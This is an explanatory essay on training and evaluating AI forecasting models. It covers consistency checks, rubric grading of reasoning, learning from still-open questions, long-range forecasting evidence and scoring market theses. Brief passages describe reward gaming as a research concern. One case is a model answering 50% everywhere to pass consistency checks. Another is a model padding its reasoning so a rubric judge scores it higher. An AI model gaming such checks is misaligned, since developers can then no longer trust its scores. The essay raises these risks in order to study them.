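For the recession forecasts, the trader moves both prices from 60% to 50%. The trader then loses log(0.6/0.5), about 0.18, on one contract and gains log(0.5/0.4), about 0.22, on the other, for a guaranteed profit of 0.04. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, the smallest that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also have a sum ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the measure is stricter near certainty.

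The score rewards forecasts that are consistent with each other. Paleka and colleagues used ten kinds of check, including whether a model gives the same answer to a reworded question. Another tests whether the model's probability of A, multiplied by its probability of B if A happens, equals its probability of both. They ran most of their forecasters, built on 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 5,000 sets of related questions. They then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on resolved questions. A correlation near 1 in the table means that forecasters with larger violations were also less accurate. The last row replaces violations with errors on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

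| Measure compared with the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the A-and-B check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations for an event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Violations across all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Some of the correlation exists because stronger models do better at most things. The combined score correlated with accuracy only a little more strongly than MMLU did, although a second way of measuring violations raised its correlations to 0.85 and 0.66. The A-and-B check looks more useful, but it was the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters, so its correlation may be lower for new models.

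Using consistency to improve a forecaster worked less well. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's contradictory answers with the nearby consistent prices that the trader would choose. This reduced violations on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably reduce other violations or make the forecasts more accurate. A model can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. The researchers warn that training on consistency could lead to this kind of gaming, and suggest having another model search for checks the forecaster is likely to fail.

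Training on outcomes can change consistency as a side effect. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on settled questions, and their post compares contradictions in its predictions for 2025 to 2028 before and after that training. Violations fell by 75% on a check of whether the probability of two events both happening fits their separate probabilities, and by 67% on a check of whether an event is at least as likely as another event that implies it. They rose by 46% on the check comparing an event with its opposite. Across the checks, violations fell by 15% on the arbitrage measure and 4% on the other measure. The reward didn't include consistency, so the model had no direct incentive to game these checks, but the improvement doesn't measure accuracy on the long-term questions.

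A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be wrong throughout. Suppose a model's forecasts all rely on a mistaken economic theory in which recessions are impossible. It can give a 0% chance of a recession and a 100% chance of no recession, then use the same theory to forecast jobs and house prices. A trader would find no contradiction to exploit, and the forecasts could be badly wrong without the checks revealing it before a recession arrived.

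### Grading the reasoning

A developer can grade how the model reached its probability, rather than the probability itself, by using a *rubric*, a list of criteria with marks for each. Chai and colleagues describe Echo, a forecasting system from UniPat AI, as choosing rubrics for the model's behaviour according to the subject of the question. In their own method, the model researches a question one line of inquiry at a time. After each one, it writes a *belief state* that records its current probabilities, the evidence, its past searches and what it still needs to find out. The software then clears everything but the question and the belief state from the model's working context, and the model continues from there.

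Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment without seeing the outcome. It grades the searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the basis for the probabilities and the accuracy of the belief state. Each of these five areas has three criteria, each worth up to two marks, for a total of 30. The reward is the share of marks earned, so 21 marks give 0.7, but a serious fault such as inventing a fact gives −1. The forecasting model therefore gets credit for careful research and reasoning within minutes of doing the work, even if the question takes months to resolve.

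Chai and colleagues applied this to a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6. They first trained it on example runs that used belief states, then used the rubric with two RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives Brier scores on ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and on the 126 Polymarket questions.

| Version of the model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.198 | 0.221 |
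| With belief states but no training | No submission | 0.193 |
| After training on example runs | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

On Polymarket, most of the improvement came before the model was trained on the rubric. The last step, PPO, improved the score by 0.015. If the difference between two versions' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, that gain is about 1.1 standard errors on 126 questions, even before allowing for correlation between questions that share the same week's news. The 0.041 gain on ForecastBench is stronger evidence.

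When Chai and colleagues used the same rubric without belief states, giving one grade to the whole run, PPO reduced accuracy on Polymarket from 69.8% to 65.1%. GRPO raised it to 73.8%. These comparisons don't include a version of the model trained on outcomes, so they don't show that the rubric is a better reward than a delayed Brier score.

Chai and colleagues also prove that grading each segment can make training less noisy without changing its average direction. The proof assumes that each segment's grade equals the final reward expected at that point. The rubric doesn't ensure this, because it weights its five areas equally and training never uses the outcomes.

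When they reviewed 150 research runs by advanced models on 30 Polymarket questions, they found that runs with reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without them. They take this as evidence that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. But it also gives little support to the idea that avoiding these errors makes forecasts more accurate, which the rubric depends on. Thirty questions are too few to settle this, and the errors might still have made the probabilities worse without changing which outcome looked more likely.

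A model could game the rubric by writing reasoning that looks careful. For example, it might reach a forecast of 70% early, then add a competing scenario and two more sources that don't affect it. After rubric training, the model's responses were 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO, mostly because of extra reasoning. The increase could reflect more thorough work or a judge that scores longer explanations higher. Like an overseer who approves a step in advance, the judge can reward only reasoning it recognises as good.

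### Learning from a question that is still open

A model that forecasts the same question several times can learn from the differences between its attempts. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the Milkyway system uses these differences to write guidance for its next attempt, without computing a reward or changing the model's weights.

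After each forecast, Milkyway writes a note in a fixed format with the prediction, the reasons for and against it, the sources it checked and any remaining concerns. Once it has at least two notes, it compares them. The comparison may show that the first forecast ignored a factor described in a new article, or missed a source that was already available. If decisive evidence still hasn't appeared, the earlier forecast may have been too confident. Wei and colleagues call this information a *pre-resolution signal*.

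An editing step turns the signal into short instructions about which factors to follow, how to find and check evidence, or when to stay uncertain. After each forecast, it can add, revise or remove a few instructions, or change nothing. It can't store a predicted answer or a fact about the question. The next attempt starts with these instructions but not the old notes.

Wei and colleagues tested the guidance on questions from FutureWorld, the daily benchmark described in the previous section. Models forecast each question repeatedly, from four days before it resolved until one day before. One version started fresh each time, another kept free-form notes, and the third used Milkyway's guidance. The table shows how many points each version's score rose over the three days.

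| Model and date | Questions | Fresh start | Free-form notes | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | 3.7 | Not run | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | 4.5 | Not run | 15.5 |

The guidance couldn't affect a forecast until two days before settlement, and the version with the guidance did better only then, which is some evidence that the guidance caused the gain. But the samples are small, and three of the four rows come from the same day, so the rows aren't four independent tests.

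One of the paper's examples is less convincing than the table. The question was about a measure of migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the correct answer was 4.48. Milkyway's first forecast was 35.20, followed by 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24, while the other two versions ended at about 27 because they used the wrong statistic. Milkyway's large correction came at the second forecast, before any guidance could have had an effect, so the guidance can at most have helped the model keep using the right statistic.

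A system can also learn the wrong lesson from changes in evidence. If a false rumour moves a forecast from 40% to 75%, the system may conclude from comparing the two notes that it should have looked harder for rumours the first time. Milkyway therefore treats its guidance as provisional. When the question resolves, it compares the guidance and notes with the outcome, then keeps, revises or withdraws each instruction.

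One outcome is a weak test of an instruction, since bad luck can make a sound method look wrong. A developer would have to check the same instruction on many questions, but Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether guidance that passed the final check helped with other questions. Milkyway could revise its guidance for the recession forecast every week from November 2026, but if no recession came, it couldn't check that guidance against the outcome until November 2029.

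## Does skill on short questions carry over to long ones?

Developers can't score the recession forecast until November 2029, but they can check how well the forecaster did on hundreds of questions that have already settled. If skill on short questions carries over to long ones, developers can use questions that settle next month to choose forecasters, and train models, for forecasting the next decade. If it doesn't, training on short questions improves a different skill, and a model with an excellent record over weeks may be no better than anyone else at forecasting 2029.

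People already rely on such records. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares forecasts from two AI systems and a human superforecaster on whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040. The systems gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and the superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can score them until 2040.

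### The short-range record

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reports. The contest has a four-month horizon, and its questions included the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot with about fifty questions a season.

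The other main evidence comes from ForecastBench, which mixes questions from prediction sites with questions about published statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares several AI systems with superforecasters and finds no statistically clear difference. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The lack of a clear difference does not show that they are equally accurate.

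These results also come from short windows. A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, and on a preliminary one after about ten. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The company's *Not So Fast* adds that superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the AI systems are competing with an old human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the gap grows less reliable with time. The institute plans a new human round this autumn.

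Some of the skill may also come from the market prices that ForecastBench supplies with its market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August, including the superforecasters. After allowing for the number of tests, none clearly beat the prices they had received. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots on the site's leaderboard.

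AI systems therefore forecast nearly as well as the best human forecasters over periods of days to months, and perhaps equally well. None of these contests tests forecasts over several years.

### How accuracy falls with distance

Comparing the scores of short and long forecasts can mislead us about how skill changes with range, because people ask different questions about next week than about the next decade. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 evenly matched teams a 50% chance of winning tomorrow, and each of 100 peaceful countries a 1% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons by 2050. If half the teams win and none of the countries acquires the weapons, the average Brier score is 0.25 for the teams and 0.0001 for the countries. Since lower Brier scores are better, forecasting would seem to get easier further into the future.

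A question's subject can affect its difficulty more than how soon it resolves. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives one reason sports matches can be so hard to predict, which is that leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams even.

The researcher niplav used records from Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, to estimate how far ahead people can usefully forecast. The estimate depended almost entirely on the method. Curves fitted to comparisons between different questions gave implausibly short horizons of about nine days or less, while comparisons between forecasts on the same question gave implausibly long average horizons of more than 10²⁰ years with one type of curve.

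When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, which keeps the subject constant, those made closer to settlement were generally more accurate. But this measures how much people learn as the date approaches. To find out whether skill carries over, researchers need the same forecasters' scores on both short and long questions.

One result comes close to answering this question. According to the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably at 300 days as ordinary forecasters could at 60. Their advantage therefore lasted for most of a year. But Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that few people have made public, scored forecasts more than about a year ahead. Older predictions are often too vague to score. Even a precise prediction may be impossible to score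 because, as Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out, an agency may stop publishing the statistic that would settle it.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored a rare set of older forecasts that had precise questions and known answers. Specialists and generalists had made these forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

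The sample was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them experts on nuclear weapons, and 34 in 1997, including 11 nuclear experts and nine experts on borders and secession. Tetlock and colleagues asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion and, in 1997, they also asked which borders would change. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was too obvious. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

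The table gives their Brier scores. The base-rate forecast is a demanding comparison because it uses the share of events that actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and window | Share that happened | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
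| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Even after 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was half that of the base-rate forecast. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On border questions, both groups' error was about a third lower than the base-rate forecast's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

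So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but it is hard to say how strong the evidence is. The nuclear result depends on only three changes: India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The main comparison between experts and non-experts uses 126 combinations of country, year and window, but many involve the same event. Pakistan's tests, for example, count as a success for forecasts made in both 1988 and 1997.

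Picking the best long-range forecasters early would also have been difficult. After five years, only one of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved "yes". Anyone choosing forecasters at that point could have judged them only on Pakistan's tests and on events that hadn't happened.

Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy declined more slowly on nuclear weapons, where experts had an early advantage, than on borders, where they had none. This fits the idea that skill carries over, but it compares only two subjects. The experts' advantage also came from knowledge of nuclear weapons, so the result gives little reason to expect that a system with a good record on oil prices and elections would do well on questions about nuclear weapons.

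Long questions also require a calculation that short ones don't. If a country has a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in any five-year period, and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is

$$1-(1-0.10)^5 \approx 41\%$$

Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave long-range answers below the compounded figure. The nuclear experts came closest to that figure. A model could estimate five-year risks very well and still make this mistake, and training on short questions would never penalise it.

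### The existential-risk tournament

A later tournament allows a more direct check, though its long questions have not yet resolved. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, about three years after the forecasts were made.

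Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But individual participants couldn't beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, though it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

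Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability that each gave to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

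The superforecasters and experts underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The real cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines did.

The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether accurate forecasters held different views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. If accurate forecasters had mostly considered the risk low, people would have had some reason to move towards that view, but the results gave no reason to favour either side.

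Skill could still carry over despite this result. Suppose the true risk is 5%, accurate forecasters all answer between 4% and 6%, and the others scatter evenly between 0% and 10%. The accurate group is much closer to the truth, but both groups average 5%, so accuracy doesn't correlate with the estimates. Still, nobody could use forecasters' records on three-year questions to decide which side of this disagreement to trust.

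### Early events that would change a long forecast

Forecasters could instead look for events in the next few years that bear on the distant outcome. Most such events bear on it only weakly. Suppose an analyst gives a country a 10% chance of having nuclear weapons in 25 years, and expects to learn within three years whether it will build an enrichment plant. The analyst thinks the plant has a 30% chance of being built if the country is heading for a weapon and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the country builds it, Bayes' rule gives

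$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.30}{0.10 \times 0.30 + 0.90 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.03}{0.21} \approx 14.3\%$$

If the country doesn't, the analyst's forecast falls to 8.9%. Learning about the plant would reduce the expected Brier score for the 25-year forecast by only about half a percent, from 0.0900 to 0.0895.

A more closely related event would help much more. With probabilities of 60% and 5%, the plant would raise the forecast to 57%, and the expected score would improve by 29%. But it is hard to find such an event that will also settle soon.

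McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for such events for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A *conditional tree* is a branching diagram that shows how a forecast would change depending on whether certain earlier events happen. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecast after learning whether it happened.

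The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, a measure of how much the answer should change a forecast on average. A question about an event that would change the forecast greatly but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. The best question due by 2030 was whether AI systems would cause one of several kinds of harm, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, while a question due in 2050 scored 6.34%.

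Those percentages are small, but popular AI questions from forecasting sites did much worse, and the best of them scored 0.28%. On average, the interview questions due by 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones. However, the ratings came from eight people predicting how much they would change their minds, and they may change them more or less than they expect.

Settling a disagreement is harder still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who searched together for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs. The concerned group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose both groups agree that an event is 1.5 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If the event happens, the concerned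 group should move to 27% and the sceptics to 0.18%, so the gap in percentage points widens. The sceptics would need about 13 independent pieces of evidence of that strength, all pointing towards catastrophe, to reach the concerned group's original 20%.

Conditional trees also leave unscored how much a short-term event should change the long-term forecast. A developer can train a model to predict whether the country will build the enrichment plant. But nobody can check within three years whether a plant should have raised the 25-year forecast to 14% or to 57%, so the model could be right about the plant and still misjudge its effect on the 25-year forecast.

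### Tests that don't take decades

AI allows tests of long-range forecasting that would be impossible with people. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as removing all knowledge of modern events from a model and asking it to forecast what came next. A developer could try this by training a model only on old text, which would amount to replay with a much older knowledge cutoff. A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier could forecast events in both 1931 and 1955.

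In such an experiment, the developer could test carry-over directly by training the model on questions that settled within a month and checking whether its 25-year forecasts improved. With several models, the developer could also check whether the best one at short range was still the best at long range.

A poor result would be hard to interpret, because there is much less text from before 1930 and the model might simply be weak. Later information could also leak in, for example through a modern introduction to an old book or a question about a war that few people in 1930 expected. There is also little history to test on, since 1900 to 2025 contains only five separate 25-year windows and questions within each share many of the same causes.

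History also happened only once, so a forecaster can get a good score by luck. In 1997 the nuclear experts in the study by Tetlock and colleagues put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out, they would have scored worse. There is no way to know which forecast was closer to the true risk. Tetlock and colleagues therefore suggest using simulations in which researchers can know the real probabilities.

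The Forecasting Research Institute is working on something similar with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which players build empires over thousands of years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute wants to compare ordinary forecasts with conditional forecasts and forecasts of what a particular change would cause. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

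Researchers could use the same method to measure range. They could save a game at turn 50, have a model estimate each empire's chance of leading at turn 60 and at turn 300, and then play the rest of the game 1,000 times. The replays would give each empire's actual chance of leading to within about three percentage points. If an empire led in 40% of the games and the model had estimated 30%, the estimate would be about ten points too low. Repeating this for many saved games and many models would show whether the models with the smallest errors at turn 60 also had the smallest at turn 300.

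A good result would show that skill on short questions can carry over to long ones in a complicated world with many competing players, but it wouldn't establish that this happens in the real world. Freeciv has fixed rules and a known list of inventions, so nothing in it resembles a technology that nobody had thought of when the forecast was made.

### Why do forecasters keep underestimating AI?

People with excellent records of predicting other subjects have mispredicted AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from people in the field.

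One explanation is that the superforecasters made a single mistake that affected many questions. Progress on mathematics, reading and general knowledge has common causes, so anyone who underestimated AI in 2022 would have been wrong about all of them. The superforecasters' average probabilities for the four outcomes in the table above were 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000, and the forecasts would look absurd. If the other three always occurred whenever the least likely one did, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That result is embarrassing, but good forecasters should sometimes have one like it. On this view, their methods are sound, and their later errors should include both overestimates and underestimates.

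The other explanation is that superforecasters' methods fail for AI. These forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened, then adjust slightly for the present case. On most subjects, this predicts better than grand theories do. But in AI, theory may have been the better guide, particularly scaling laws, according to which models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data.

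The first explanation accounts well for the 2022 forecasts, which were made before the surprise. It works less well for more recent ones, since by then forecasters knew they had been too cautious. In summer 2026, Metaculus forecasters still gave only a 15% chance that a bot would win the Cup, and one did, according to Astral Codex Ten. One miss is weak evidence, and lists of misses tend to leave out the forecasts that went well. An older Metaculus analysis of all the forecasts about AI on its site found that they clearly beat naive baselines.

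If the second explanation is right, training on short questions could make a model worse at forecasting AI over several years, because the model earns reward on those questions by expecting little change. Telling the model to expect faster progress may not fix this. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that when they ask a forecasting model to adopt the view that AI will advance quickly, it raises all its AI estimates without working out what the view implies.

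The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

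## Why is a market thesis so hard to score?

Unlike a forecasting question, a market thesis usually doesn't specify in advance what will settle it, so people can still disagree about whether it was right long after the events it describes. For example, an investor might ask a model for an idea in November 2026 and get the answer "Electricity demand will lift grid-equipment makers over five years." The argument is that data centres, electric cars and heat pumps will need more power, so utilities will buy more transformers and cables, and the companies that make them will prosper.

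### How the thesis can mislead

The argument could be right and the shares could still lose money. Suppose that by 2031 demand has grown as predicted and the companies earn 60% more per share. Investors already expected this in 2026 and were paying 30 times annual earnings for the shares, but in 2031 they pay only 18 times. The price has changed by a factor of 1.6 × 18/30 = 0.96, a loss of 4%. Conversely, if demand stays flat but a new tariff keeps out foreign transformers, the shares may double, and a reward based on the price would reinforce an argument that was wrong.

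The thesis could also be right but late. If utilities put off their orders until 2032, the shares might do no better than the market up to November 2031 and then double. In November 2031 nobody could tell this thesis from a wrong one, because an investor who was wrong would also ask for more time.

A general rise in share prices can make a poor thesis look good. To remove its effect, analysts usually split a return like this:

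$$R_s - R_f = \alpha + \beta(R_m - R_f)$$

$R_s$ is the return on the shares, $R_m$ the return on the whole market and $R_f$ the return on something safe, such as government bills. *Beta* ($\beta$) measures how strongly the shares move with the market, and *alpha* ($\alpha$) is the part of their return that market movements don't explain. If the market returns 50 percentage points more than bills over the five years and the shares have a beta of 1.3, they should beat bills by 65 points from market exposure alone. If they beat bills by only 60, the thesis has an alpha of −5 points, even though the investor has made a lot of money.

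Investors also revise their claims. Five companies fit the thesis in 2026, and by 2031 their shares have returned −40%, −20%, 10%, 20% and 30%, an average of zero. But in 2028 the investor decided the thesis was really about cables and replaced the two worst companies with two cable makers whose shares had already doubled. If the final report counts the new list's returns from 2026, the average is 52%.

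Finally, the model might have left out "over five years". A thesis with no end date can't fail, and its author can declare success on any day the shares are far enough ahead. Assume the shares are as likely to beat the market as to lag it, with a relative volatility of 20% a year. They then have about a 34% chance of being at least 20% ahead at the end of five years, but about a 68% chance of being that far ahead at some point during the five years.

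### Writing claims that someone can score

The investor can avoid several of these problems by turning the thesis into dated claims with probabilities. The table shows one version for five named companies.

| Claim | Probability | When it settles |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' combined order backlog at the end of 2027 is at least 25% larger than at the end of 2025 | 65% | Spring 2028 |
| US electricity sales in 2028 are at least 8% above their 2025 level | 60% | Early 2029 |
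| The companies' combined operating profit in 2029 is at least 50% above its 2025 level | 50% | Spring 2030 |
| Equal investments in the five shares on 16 November 2026 beat a named world share index by at least 15 percentage points by 14 November 2031, including dividends | 40% | November 2031 |

The investor also has to specify the sources and some rules, such as adding the proceeds to the index if another firm buys one of the companies, and counting a bankruptcy as a total loss. The investor can revise the forecast, but each revision is a new forecast with its own date, and the old one is still scored.

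The first result now arrives in about 17 months instead of five years. But the first three claims are about the industry, and only the last tests whether the shares were cheap in 2026. An investor could get the first three right and still lose money for the reason in the first example.

The list also omits the thesis's causal claim, that the shares will beat the index because profits rise. The model might give the shares a 55% chance of beating the index if profits rise as claimed and a 25% chance if they don't, which average to the 40% in the table. Only one of those cases will happen, so nobody can check the estimate for the other, and a single result is weak evidence about the estimate that can be checked. The list also covers less than the thesis does. If the big winner is a company that first sells shares in 2028, the model will have been right about the industry, but the scored claims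 won't include its best result. Yes-or-no claims also treat a lead of 15 points the same as a lead of 150.

I think these losses are usually worth accepting, since the original sentence can't be scored at all.

### How long a record does it take?

Even well-written claims produce only one result about money per thesis, so judging the model that wrote them takes a long record. Investors usually summarise such a record with the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides the average return above the safe rate by its volatility:

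$$S = \frac{E[R - R_f]}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $R - R_f$. A portfolio that beats government bills by 10 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. After $T$ years of independent returns, its average is about $S\sqrt{T}$ standard errors above zero, so the record needed to distinguish it from zero at the usual 5% level is

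$$T = \left(\frac{1.96}{S}\right)^2$$

At 0.5, this is about 15 years. The portfolio then has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because its result will fall below its expected value half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires using 2.8 in place of 1.96.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years to reach 1.96 standard errors on average | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
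| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Even for the whole US stock market, ten years of returns leave a large uncertainty in the Sharpe ratio. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* reports a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for 2011 to 2020.

Real returns often make the wait longer. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) shows that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12, as many analysts do, doesn't generally give the correct annual ratio. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the next month's, this method overstates the annual ratio by about 17%. This matters for assets that rarely trade, because their owners tend to report changes in value gradually.

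Occasional large losses also make a thesis harder to score, because they lengthen the record needed. In *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, Bailey and López de Prado work out how long that record has to be when returns don't follow a normal distribution. A strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally loses a lot might have a monthly skewness of −2 (a measure of lopsidedness) and an excess kurtosis of 10 (a measure of extreme results). The standard approximation then raises the required record from 15 years to about 21.

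Counting correct theses doesn't help much. If a model is right 55% of the time when chance would give 50%, the number of independent theses needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 384$$

where 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong result. At ten theses a year, writing them takes 38 years, and the last ones settle five years later. A signal that makes one independent prediction every trading day, with the same 55% hit rate, gets there in about 18 months. Writing all 384 theses this week wouldn't solve the problem, because they would share the same interest rates and recessions, as ten-year forecasting questions do.

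A hit rate also ignores how much each thesis earns or loses. An investor who is right 55% of the time but loses twice as much on each mistake as they gain on each success will lose money over time. In venture capital, where a few investments produce most of the profit, an investor can be wrong nearly every time and still do very well.

### The best of many backtests

Waiting 38 years is impractical, so developers test trading strategies on past prices. Like replay, this *backtest* gives an answer immediately. It also lets the developer try many strategies on the same history and keep the best.

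If $N$ worthless strategies each have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best of them will still look good. Over $T$ years its ratio will average about

$$\frac{E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_N)]}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where each $Z$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. With five years of data, the best of 10 worthless strategies has an average ratio of about 0.7. The best of 45 reaches 1.0, and the best of 1,000 reaches about 1.45. Someone who saw only that last record would conclude that its Sharpe ratio was more than three standard errors above zero.

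Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct the Sharpe ratio for the number of strategies tried and for non-normal returns. The correction requires developers to disclose how many strategies they tried, which analysts rarely do, according to Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*. They also warn that when past market movements affect later ones, an overfitted strategy's expected return on new data can be negative instead of zero. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, still describe conclusions drawn from the ratio as "routinely flawed".

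RL makes this harder to correct because a training run changes the policy thousands of times in response to rewards from one price history. It searches a huge number of related strategies, and nobody knows what value to use for $N$. The safest test is on a period that neither the training process nor the developer has used, so a five-year thesis needs another five years of data.

### Prices along the way

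Share prices change every second, so they seem to give the investor feedback long before 2031. If transformer orders come in above expectations next spring, for example, the shares should rise then.

But checking the price more often doesn't shorten the record needed to measure an average return. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is a daily ratio of about 0.031, which takes roughly 3,900 trading days (again 15 years) to distinguish from zero. The daily signal with the 55% hit rate needs only 18 months because it makes a new prediction each day, while a thesis checked every day is still only one prediction. If the signal's wins and losses are the same size, its annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.6, compared with 0.3 for ten equally good theses a year.

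An interim price also rewards a model for predicting what other investors will soon believe. For example, the grid shares might trade at 120 when a careful analyst correctly expects them to be worth 100 in 2031. Over the next year, there might be a 60% chance that enthusiasm pushes them to 150 and a 40% chance that they drop straight to 100. The expected price in a year is then 130, a gain of 8%, so a model trained on one-year returns should recommend buying. A model trained on five-year returns should recommend selling, because a buyer who holds until 2031 would lose 17%. Training on the earlier price would teach the model to buy into bubbles, which may be profitable for someone who intends to sell next year, but the investor asked about 2031.

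Losses can also end a good position before it pays off. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in 1997 that professional managers who bet against wrong prices mostly use other people's money. If a price moves further from its true value, the bet becomes more attractive, but clients see a loss and may withdraw their funds, forcing the manager to sell at the worst time.

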